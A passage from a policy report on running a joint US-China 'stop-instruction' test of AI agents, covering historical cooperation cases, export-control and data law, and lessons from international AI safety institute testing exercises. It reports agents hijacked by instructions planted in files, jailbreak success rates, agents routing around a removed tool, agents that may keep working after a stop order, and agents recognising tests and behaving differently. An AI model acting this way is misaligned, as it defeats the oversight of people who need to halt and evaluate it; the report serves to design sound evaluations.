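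The effect on scientists in China is less clear. Flynn and colleagues found no fall in their average productivity. But *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin, Paluskiewicz and colleagues, 2023) found that the average quality of papers fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. The results don't necessarily conflict, since scientists can publish as much as before but in worse journals, and the second study looks at the group with the most to lose.

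A survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities gives some idea of the reasons. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) found that about 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey had no comparison group, and worried people may have been more likely to answer it.

A loss of a few per cent is small, but these figures are averages over large groups and can't include projects that nobody dared to propose. The pandemic also made work with China harder from 2020, and even a good comparison group may not fully remove that effect.

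Joint work shrank without a government ban because individual scientists decided that it wasn't worth the risk to their careers. A project agreement that names the staff and records their government's permission would reduce that risk. CERC had this kind of backing and kept working during the same years, though one programme is weak evidence that the backing was the reason.

### Comparing the cases

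The table compares the four nuclear cases with the four civil ones. "Secrets separable" means the partners could do the work without exposing other secrets.

| Case | Narrow task? | Equal contributions? | Secrets separable? | Sponsor at home | Survived a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British laser at T-3, 1969 | Yes | No, British instrument and Soviet machine | Yes | Heads of fusion research | Yes, Czechoslovakia |
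| Code locks, 1962 | Yes | No, one-way | Yes, for early locks | US Defense Department | No continuing arrangement |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Mostly, with precautions | Leaders and foreign ministers | Ended before one came |
| US-Russian laboratory work, 1992–2014 | No | No, American money | Partly | Laboratory directors, later governments | No, Crimea |
| Apollo-Soyuz, 1975 | Yes | Roughly | Yes | National leaders | Flight done, follow-up lost |
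| Smallpox, 1967–1980 | Yes | No, different contributions | Mostly, but see Alibek's account | Governments, through the WHO | Yes, several |
| Flu samples after 2011 | Yes | No, samples for benefits | Mostly | Health ministries | Old system broke in 2007 |
| CERC, 2011–2020 | No | Each side paid its own | Partly, firms held back | Presidents | Reached its end, not renewed |

The best-supported pattern is that projects that finished a definite task could mostly do so without revealing much else, as Coe and Vaynman would expect. When companies in CERC couldn't separate their secrets from the work, they withheld them, and the joint part of the research suffered.

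Equal contributions seem to matter less than negotiators might think. The British brought a laser to Moscow, the Soviets provided the plasma, and both got what they wanted. Arrangements broke down over fairness when one side felt it was only giving, as Indonesia did, or only receiving, as Russia did by 2014. An American and a Chinese institute could therefore contribute quite different things to the stop-instruction test, if each wants what the other brings.

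The table doesn't show whether a project needs a sponsor at home, because every case in it had one. Finding out would require cases without sponsors, and those projects probably ended before anyone heard of them.

Narrow tasks appear to survive crises better, but this is partly because they are often shorter and so less likely to encounter one. If there is a 10% chance each year of a crisis bad enough to end joint work, a six-month project has about a 5% chance of encountering one, and a 20-year programme has an 88% chance. The American and Russian laboratories worked together for two decades, so their collaboration may have been more resilient than a laser experiment that lasted months.

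Eight cases are also too few to separate the effects of the conditions. Even if each of the first four conditions had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations. Most of the narrow projects also had separable secrets, so either feature could explain why they worked.

Selection bias is a more serious problem, because people write histories of projects that succeeded, often ones they took part in. Bucknall and colleagues note that how governments manage the risks of working with a rival state is opaque, so a proposal that officials rejected may leave no public trace. CERC isn't typical either. Joanna Lewis calls it the most ambitious bilateral model of its kind in a paper that predates her book on clean energy cooperation with China. The book draws on 434 agreements between China and 43 countries, according to Legal Planet's *How to Cooperate with China on Climate*.

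When records of failed projects are missing, a factor can seem to affect success when it doesn't. Suppose rivals once proposed 40 narrow projects and 40 broad ones, and 10 of each succeeded, so narrowness made no difference. Small projects that fail tend to leave fewer records, such as budgets and audits, than large ones. If records survive for all the successes, but for only 2 of the 30 narrow failures and 20 of the 30 broad ones, a historian would calculate a success rate of 83% for narrow projects and 33% for broad ones.

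Vaynman and Volpe reduce this problem by searching for failed negotiations as well as signed treaties, and by covering every technology that meets their criteria. They can still count only the attempts that left a record. Their cases are also about limiting weapons, and no comparable list exists for joint research between rivals.

Starting with a narrow project makes sense even without the evidence of these histories, because a small failure does little damage. The two institutes should also agree at the start to publish an account of what went wrong if their work on the stop-instruction test breaks down. Almost none of their predecessors published one.

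## What do export-control and data laws allow?

An American and a Chinese institute could lawfully run most of the stop-instruction test today if they used public models and invented files. The law becomes an obstacle when one side wants to share unpublished material. Under American rules, whether it can do so depends mostly on what the information is and who receives it. Chinese law has similar rules but gives officials more discretion over what counts as sensitive.

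### When a conversation counts as an export

The US Export Administration Regulations cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

If an American engineer discloses controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. SEMI (2026), a chip industry association, lists phone calls, e-mails, webinars, demonstrations and site tours among the ways this can happen. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule, so a Chinese citizen with a green card may receive controlled technology that a Chinese colleague on a work visa may not.

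Two exemptions keep most ordinary science out of these rules. One covers published information, meaning anything the public can get and is free to pass on, such as a journal article or a freely downloadable model. The other covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

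The second exemption covers the results of the research but not all the material used to produce them. If a developer lends the American institute confidential code for the stop-instruction test, showing that code to the Chinese team can still be an export, even though anyone may read the resulting paper.

The institutes could also accidentally lose the exemption through the terms of the project agreement. The regulations let a sponsor check a paper for its own trade secrets, and they allow for review by the US government. But if a clause let the Chinese institute veto publication, the results would fall under export control until the veto expired, although the institutes might still not need a licence to share them.

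A licence is usually required only for items on the Commerce Control List. Most ordinary software isn't on it and can go to China freely. That probably includes a mock file server and a program that sends stop orders. Some tools for breaking into computers are on the list, so the institutes would have a harder time sharing a version of the test in which the agent attacks a network.

Whether an export needs a licence can depend more on the recipient than on the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that can't receive even ordinary American software without a licence, and its default is often to refuse one. The list includes several Chinese universities with military ties. In March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which a year earlier had helped host a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Published information and fundamental research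 stay exempt even for listed organisations, so American scientists can still discuss published work with the academy.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce. It set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless it extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The American institute would need to confirm which rule applies and who owns its partner before sending anything unpublished.

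### Access to models

No American export control now applies specifically to model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created one for the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The general export rules still apply, so a developer would need a licence to send unpublished weights to an organisation on the Entity List, or to anyone who would use them for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

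The US government can also restrict access to specific models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it received an export control directive on 12 June 2026. The directive ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

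Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department had lifted the restrictions by 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

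As written, the order shut out not only China but also the British government testers who had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before its release. A project that depends on one closed American model could therefore lose access to it in an afternoon, despite any agreement between the two institutes. The test plan should name a substitute model and specify what happens to a set of runs that is interrupted.

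It's less clear whether a Chinese tester who only sends instructions to a model on an American server receives an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance on cloud computing, under which a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". By that logic, the tester would receive only the model's answers. The June order is hard to reconcile with this, because it stopped people from using the models even though they never received the weights. Giving remote access is therefore safer than sending the weights, but export law may still restrict it.

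Developers can be stricter than the law. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have excluded companies whose majority owners are in China, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese institute might need the developer's consent even when it doesn't need a licence.

### The November 2026 rule on chips

The rule that removed the control on weights also tightened limits on access to computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Since Bessent's Treasury also leads the AI dialogue, Chinese officials can reasonably wonder whether it wants to share safety methods or hold back Chinese AI, and it may well want both.

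Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide companies based in China with a large amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, summed across the data centre. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. A server with eight of these chips would use about 1% of the limit, and the stop-instruction test should need only a few such servers.

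However, the limit applies to everything the data centre provides to such customers, including through linked sites, so even a small project could push a centre over the limit if it is already close. The rule also applies to operators who change how they use chips they already have. The control applies to exported chips, so running the test on servers in the United States seems to avoid it.

Export controls can complicate a joint test even in a neutral third country. Singapore would be an obvious place to hold one, but it is among five countries for which the rule adds a general licence requirement for advanced chips. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from that requirement, but not from the separate limit on serving Chinese customers. According to Holland & Knight, that limit can also cover a data centre whose non-Chinese customer provides AI models to a Chinese company.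 A Singaporean institute acting as the go-between may be such a customer.

It is unclear whether a Chinese government institute counts as the relevant kind of customer. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to "companies" in some places and "an entity" in others. BIS considers licence applications case by case. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, because the bureau had supported a bill to expand its powers over remote access and Congress has not passed it.

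Training a model would create more legal risk than testing one. In May 2025 BIS warned that providing chips or computing services to train models for Chinese companies is a red flag for possible weapons or military intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The institutes should therefore treat any later plan to jointly train more obedient agents as a new project with its own legal review.

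### American limits on data and on NASA

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in effect since April 2025, restricts deals that give China, or people and companies tied to it, access to large collections of Americans' personal data. Covered collections include genomic data on more than 100 people, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, and health or financial data on more than 10,000 people. The rule applies even if the data is anonymised or encrypted.

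If the American institute copied a real hospital's file server, with records of 12,000 patients, the data would exceed the health threshold. The rule would then bar the institute from selling or licensing the records to the Chinese institute. It could hire a Chinese contractor with access to the records only if it met strict security requirements. Unpaid research exchanges generally fall outside the rule, and so does much federally funded research. Using invented patient records would avoid the issue altogether.

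Since 2011, Congress has used annual spending laws to bar NASA from using its funds for bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. To get an exception, the agency must certify to Congress, in consultation with the FBI, that the work won't pass on technology with security or economic implications. The ban also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which has a large role in American AI policy, but not the Commerce Department, which houses the American AI safety institute. Because the ban applies only to bilateral work, NASA can attend a multilateral meeting where Chinese scientists are present.

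### What Chinese law adds

China's data rules are fairly permissive for ordinary research. Provisions that its internet regulator issued in March 2024 allow data from academic cooperation to leave the country without going through the main export procedures, provided that it contains no personal information or "important data". A Chinese institute could use this exemption to send transcripts about invented files abroad.

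China, like the United States, sets thresholds for sending real personal data abroad. An organisation that sends out the ordinary personal information of more than a million people in a year, or the sensitive information of 10,000, must normally pass a government security assessment. Smaller transfers may need a standard contract or a certificate. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and telecoms networks, face stricter rules.

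"Important data" is harder to define. In the Data Security Law, the term covers data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or public health. The 2024 provisions made compliance easier, because organisations need not treat data as important unless the authorities have told them it is or announced it publicly. The Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without approval. The American safety institute is not a law enforcement body, but its parent department enforces export controls, so a cautious Chinese partner might ask for approval anyway.

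Chinese export controls work much like the American ones. The Export Control Law applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreigner, which resembles a deemed export. The Commerce Ministry also keeps a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need a licence. Since 2020 the licensed category has included "AI interactive interface technology", which covers methods for understanding what a user wants. Officials could argue that this includes the software an AI agent uses to interpret an order to stop. But Chinese developers publish many complete models, so the authorities evidently don't apply the catalogue to everything it might cover.

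State-secret law is the most serious obstacle for the Chinese institute. The law, revised in 2024, covers classified matters of national security and interest, explicitly including those in science and technology. The revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. Giving state secrets to a foreign organisation can lead to life imprisonment in the worst cases. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, also protects documents and data "related to national security and interests", even if they are unclassified.

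A score showing that an unreleased Chinese agent ignores stop orders might fall under any of these laws. The institute's staff couldn't tell from the text alone, because the answer depends on an official's judgement. They can ask the secrecy authorities to decide a doubtful case, and should do so before the first run, when a refusal would waste little work.

### The Science and Technology Agreement

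The umbrella agreement that the two governments first signed in 1979 seems well suited to cover a joint test. It lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. That December, the governments amended it and extended it for five years from the lapse, so it runs until August 2029 unless one of them withdraws.

The new version is narrower. It covers basic research between government bodies and, according to the State Department, will not support the development of critical and emerging technologies. It strengthens the terms on transparency and on data reciprocity, which means each side should get comparable access to the data from joint work. American officials had complained that Chinese partners held data back. It also includes safeguards for researchers' safety and security, a concern for Americans because China can bar foreigners from leaving the country during an investigation.

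AI work probably falls outside the agreement. The US government's 2024 list of critical and emerging technologies includes AI, as well as methods for assessing AI systems and making them safer. Supporters of the stop-instruction test could reasonably argue that watching whether an agent halts is basic research and develops no technology, but a cautious agency would be unlikely to rely on that argument without written confirmation from the State Department.

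Excluding the test from the agreement wouldn't make it illegal. The agreement supports cooperation between government bodies, and universities can work together without it. The two governments could also write a separate arrangement for AI safety. Including the test would help an agency defend the work against political criticism and would provide standard terms on intellectual property, but the institutes would still need any export licence the law requires.

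### Sorting the stop-instruction test

The table sorts the parts of the test by their legal status in late November 2026. "Barred" includes cases where the authorities would almost certainly refuse permission.

| Part | Free | Needs a licence or approval | Barred | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Invented files | Large sets of real personal data leaving China | Selling bulk American health data to the Chinese side; Chinese state secrets | What China treats as important data |
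| Code | Published test software | Unpublished American code for an Entity List organisation | Classified code | Whether China's catalogue covers agent software |
| Transcripts | Runs of public models on invented files | Transcripts that reveal controlled technology | Transcripts that China has classified | Scores that expose weaknesses in unreleased Chinese models |
| Model access | Openly released weights | Unpublished American weights for an Entity List organisation | Any model under an order like that of June 2026 | Remote use of a closed American model |
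| Staff visits | Talks about published methods, with a visa | Tours or demonstrations that reveal controlled technology | Bilateral visits paid for by NASA without certification | What American visitors may record in China |

A 2020 presidential proclamation further complicates visits by denying student and exchange visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support the Chinese military. The Chinese institute would also need permission to send abroad any employee who handles state secrets. Video calls don't require visas, but they can be exports or deemed exports just as visits can.

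The parallel version of the test, which uses public models and invented files, falls almost entirely in the "Free" column. The institutes could publish the test plan and software before either side ran anything. The exemption for published information would then cover both, leaving little to license. A mixed team working on an unreleased model would fall under all of the last three columns. Its lawyers would need a written classification of the code from BIS, the developer's consent, and a ruling on the scores from the Chinese secrecy authorities. Any of these could take longer than the test itself.

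## How can two sides run the same test and trust the result?

Suppose the American and Chinese institutes run the parallel version of the stop-instruction test, each on its own country's agents. The Americans report that agents failed to stop in 6% of scenarios, and the Chinese report 11%. The Chinese agents may be less likely to stop when told to. But the institutes may have set up the test differently, or one of them may have happened to use harder scenarios.

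Governments have already encountered the problem of differing test set-ups. A testing network that doesn't include China has run three joint exercises, and in the first, three institutes gave the same model noticeably different scores.

### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes (AISIs) tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. They wanted to see whether their scores would match, so it didn't matter that they expected at least two of the benchmarks to be easy for the model.

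One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes asked the model to reason step by step and first showed it eight worked examples. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. The scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on how much the model could write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%.

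The British score was 94.8%. The British and American results have margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points. If these are standard errors, the remaining gap of 1.6 points is about twice the standard error of the difference. The debugging probably left some small difference in set-up.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that have no answer, to see whether the model makes one up. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Americans scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporeans at 77.5 and the British at 73.3. The Americans had spent extra time on the prompt, given detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The others gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. Nobody had made a mistake, and a government that wanted its national model to look good could raise its score in a similar way by working harder on the prompts, without falsifying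 anything.

Only the Americans ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English. The institutes concluded that they needed native speakers.

### The same questions in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which the network announced in February 2025. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards). Singapore ran the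 tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin respectively. A third model judged the replies, and native speakers checked its judgements.

Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. Jailbreaking caused the most trouble. In the Japanese team's tests, jailbreaks worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% of the time in English.

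The judge model was too lenient, especially in Japanese. The Japanese team read 400 replies from one of the models and found 81 unacceptable. The judge had flagged only 41 of those, though it never flagged a reply that the humans accepted. The share of replies rated acceptable would have been 90% with the judge alone and 80% with human checks. If an automatic scorer in the stop-instruction test missed half of the failures, a true failure rate of 11% would appear as 5.5%, which alone could explain the gap between the two institutes.

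Translation changed some of the questions. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying, so the request no longer sounded like a crime. Another prompt asked for help infringing the copyright of a T. S. Eliot poem, but that copyright had already expired in Canada, where the Cantonese reviewers worked. A polite Chinese translation of an order to stop might likewise read more like a suggestion.

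Human reviewers disagreed with each other too. When a model repeated a password from the prompt, apparently by accident, the reviewer of the Chinese replies counted this as a successful attack, but the reviewer of the English replies didn't. The reviewers could see the judge's verdict before giving their own. The Japanese team recommended hiding the verdict, and the network did so in the next exercise.

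### Agents that commit fraud or break into computers

The third exercise, in July 2025, is the closest model for the stop-instruction test because it dealt with AI agents. The same nine members took part as in the second exercise. The United States isn't listed among them, but it attended the network's meeting that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Part of the exercise also used software written by the American institute.

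*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands of work. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its team gave two agents, A and B, 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with imitation tools such as a fake e-mail service. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless in themselves, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

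Singapore ran the main tests, and the other members mostly translated tasks and marked results in their own languages. France and Kenya also contributed tasks, and France and South Korea ran variations of the test. Agent A behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and agent B in 23%. These rates are well below those of the second exercise, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

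A low rate of harm didn't always mean that an agent was careful. The agents were sometimes harder to hijack in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at following the planted instructions. They also often started a harmful task but failed to finish it because a translated tool broke. The Canadian reviewers expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. Incompetence could also make an agent look obedient in the stop-instruction test.

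UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two judge models disagreed with the human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases on average. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task, then paused to ask a question. The humans failed it for what it had already done, while some judge models passed it because it hadn't finished. The judge models were more lenient than the humans in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. If that pattern held in a US-China test, automatic scoring would make the Chinese results look worse even if the agents behaved identically.

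The United Kingdom led the second strand, which tested how well agents could hack. Teams from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia gave two open models, E and F, practice tasks in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They used 79 tasks from a benchmark called Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time.

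With the standard prompt, model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks and 10.5% of Cybench tasks, and model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect on scores. More elaborate prompts lowered Intercode scores by up to about 6 points, but prompts had no statistically significant effect in the overall analysis.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while model F's hardly changed, possibly because model F's other settings already prevented it from choosing unlikely words. Two institutes could therefore use the same temperature and still run the model differently.

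The report's summary of key findings gives this result the other way round, with model F getting worse, and UK AISI repeats that version on its website. The detailed analysis names model E in several places, so somebody probably swapped the labels. In a joint project between rivals, a mistake like this could start a diplomatic argument, so both sides should recalculate the headline results from the raw logs before anyone announces them.

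Removing a tool had surprisingly little effect. When the testers took away the tool for running Python programs, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead, though this took many times more computation. An agent that keeps working after being told to stop may find similar workarounds, so cutting off one tool may not be enough to stop it.

Errors in the test setup caused some of the agents' failures. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment in 40% of model F's failed attempts and 13% of model E's. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, so the share of failures caused by bugs is probably lower than these figures.

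### What tests among partners leave open

The three exercises show that institutes can find out why their scores differ if they show each other everything. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes did this by exchanging code and logs. An American and a Chinese institute might not be allowed to do the same, or each might suspect the other of editing the logs first.

The partners also had little reason to cheat. They were testing methods, with models that mostly came from outside their governments, and no country's standing depended on the score. In the second exercise and the fraud strand of the third, most members relied on tests that Singapore had run for them. Rivals would be unlikely to let one side run the test, so the first exercise, in which members ran the tests separately and compared results openly, is the better precedent.

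In 2025 two commercial rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, went a little further and tested each other's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites this as an example of competitors working together on safety, and argues that joint testing can catch problems that a single company tends to overlook. He also warns that fear of competition law may discourage such work. Both companies are American and answer to the same courts, so their experience is weak evidence of how a Chinese developer would treat an American tester.

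The July 2025 exercise appears to be the network's most recent. Its members have since begun writing down what they learned, and presented their first guidance for outside testers at a 2026 meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make evaluations comparable, draw out a model's best performance and keep proper logs. The document is public, so a Chinese institute could use it as a starting point without joining the network. The members plan to work on guidance for testing agents next.

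### What the test plan must fix

The table lists the choices two institutes would have to write down and whether each one changed the results in the exercises. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

| Choice | Did it move results? | In the stop-instruction test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Not tested alone, but larger models were usually safer in South Korea's runs | The exact release, and the numerical precision at which it runs |
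| Sampling settings | Yes for model E, hardly for A and F | Temperature and all related settings |
| Prompts and translation | Gaps of up to 9 points in 2024, no clear effect on hacking in 2025 | The full task and stop order in both languages |
| Tools | Little effect on success, a large one on effort | A list of tools, and which ones still work after the order |
| Number of attempts | Many tasks succeeded on some attempts and failed on others | The same number of runs for each scenario |
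| Time and token budget | Yes when too small in 2024, no when doubled in 2025 | How long to keep recording after the order |
| Scoring rule | Yes, it helped cause the maths gap in 2024 | What counts as stopping, and the software that decides |
| Human checks | Yes, by 10 points for one model in Japanese | Reviewers from both sides who can't see each other's verdicts |
| Failed runs | Probably, since up to 40% of failed hacking attempts showed signs of environment trouble | A separate category for runs that break |

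Failed runs in the stop-instruction test can make an agent look more obedient than it is, whereas a broken environment in the hacking exercise made an agent look less capable. An agent that crashes just before the order to stop will do nothing afterwards, and software that doesn't check for crashes would record that it stopped. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, and an agent that has already given up can't disobey the order either. The test plan should therefore count a run only if the agent was still working when the order arrived.

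The institutes also have to agree on whether to count broken runs in the total. Agent A's pass rate in English is 57% in Canada's part of the third report and 60% in France's. This may be because the French team left out runs that nobody could score. If 89 of 156 runs passed, the rate is 57%, but leaving out eight unusable runs would raise it to 60%.

The budget matters for a similar reason. If the software stops recording ten seconds after the order, a slow agent may not have had time to disobey. In 2025, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly changed the hacking scores, but Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models could make better use of a larger budget. A short trial with different limits would show how much time the test needs.

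Before comparing their own agents, the two institutes should both run the whole test on the same public model, since neither would have a reason to hide the cause of any difference in their results. This would serve the same purpose as the seismologists' exchange of known yields. The 2024 exercise also led its members to discuss registering the test plan in advance, which would stop either side from changing the scoring rule after seeing the results.

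### Could the gap be chance?

Even a perfect set-up leaves random error, because each institute tests only a sample of the situations an agent might face. Suppose each runs 200 independent scenarios, and agents fail to stop in 12 of the American ones and 22 of the Chinese ones. The standard error, or typical size of the random error in the gap, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

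where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates and $n$ is the number of scenarios on each side. With rates of 0.06 and 0.11 and 200 scenarios, this gives 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The gap of 5 points is 1.8 times as large. By the usual convention, statisticians want a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors before they call it significant, so this one may be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 10.4 points, so the data fit equal obedience almost as well as they fit a gap of 10 points.

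The institutes can work out in advance how many scenarios they need. They might want an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number for each side is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.1543 / 0.0025, or about 480 scenarios per side. With only 200 each, the institutes would have less than an even chance of detecting the gap.

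Two institutes need many scenarios to show that their results match. If they want a trial on a public model to confirm that their set-ups agree to within about 2 percentage points, and the failure rate is around 8.5%, each needs roughly 1,500 independent scenarios. They could use fewer by running the same scenarios and comparing the results one by one, because an unusually hard scenario would then affect both sides.

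It would be tempting to save money by writing 20 scenarios and running each one ten times. That also produces 200 runs, but they contain much less information. If one scenario happens to deliver the stop order while the agent is copying a large folder, and the agent always finishes copying, it will fail all ten times. The institute will have found one weakness and counted it as ten failures. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that the data are really worth is

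$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k \times m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of scenarios, $m$ is the number of runs of each, and $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes are within a scenario. If $\rho$ is 0, every run counts in full. If it is 1, repeats add nothing. With 20 scenarios, ten runs each and $\rho$ at 0.5, the 200 runs are worth about 36, and the standard error of the gap rises from 2.8 to about 6.5 points.

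Repeated runs still help show whether an agent fails in a given situation every time or only occasionally. In the hacking exercise, model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so a single attempt would not have shown how reliably it could solve those tasks. But the uncertainty fell little after about five attempts. Two institutes with a fixed budget should therefore spend most of it on new scenarios. They should also use a statistical model that groups the runs by scenario, as the British institute's model grouped them by task in 2025.

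A gap between two results can be statistically significant but too small to matter. France's AI evaluation institute recommends deciding before a test which results would change the next step. For the stop-instruction test, the institutes might agree that a gap below 3 points needs no explanation, however many scenarios they run.

### When an agent recognises the test

An agent that realises it is being tested may stop when told to, but ignore the same instruction in real use. In one July 2025 task, an agent had to invent a false identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. The agent complied, but described the job as an exercise with a fictional character and advised using such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues noticed at least two such cases for agent A in English and five for agent B, out of 156 tasks each. Poorly simulated tools explain many of these cases,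 but not all.

Here, recognising the test may have made the agent look worse than it was, if it would have refused to commit real fraud. In the stop-instruction test, an agent might ignore the order because it thinks nothing is at stake, or obey it because it expects a good mark. The few recorded cases can't show which is more common. The true number may also be higher, because an agent can recognise a test without writing that down.

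A protocol can call for both institutes to make the scenarios realistic. In 2025 one imitation tool for searching GitHub, a website where programmers store code, didn't accept the site's usual search terms. A mock file server would need plausible dates, half-finished drafts and duplicate copies, since a folder of 50 neat files called "document" would look like a test to a person as well as to an AI model.

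The institutes should also search each agent's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test, and report the failure rate with and without those runs. For example, if the agent mentions a test in 30 of 200 runs and stops in all 30, but fails in 12 of the others, its failure rate is 6% overall and 7.1% among the runs where it didn't mention a test. This works only if the developer lets the testers see the reasoning.

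Another check is to run the same scenarios twice, once unchanged and once with a sentence telling the agent that it is in a test. If the agent fails much less often when told, the institutes should be suspicious of a good score on the unchanged scenarios, since the agent may have guessed that some of those were tests too. If telling the agent makes no difference, the result is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised the test both times.

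None of this would catch a developer that saw the scenarios beforehand and deliberately trained its agent to obey in them, so it matters who holds the scenarios. The best check would be to compare the test results with records of what agents did when ordinary users told them to stop. Those records are messier than test results, and the companies that own them may not want to share them, but they come from real use, where agents had no test to recognise.

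## Who may see the model, the data and the test questions?

The visitor (the institute that wants to check the other side's agent) has to keep its stop-instruction scenarios away from a developer that could train on them. The host, which owns the agent, has an even stronger reason to protect its model weights. If neither agrees to share, they can't run the test.

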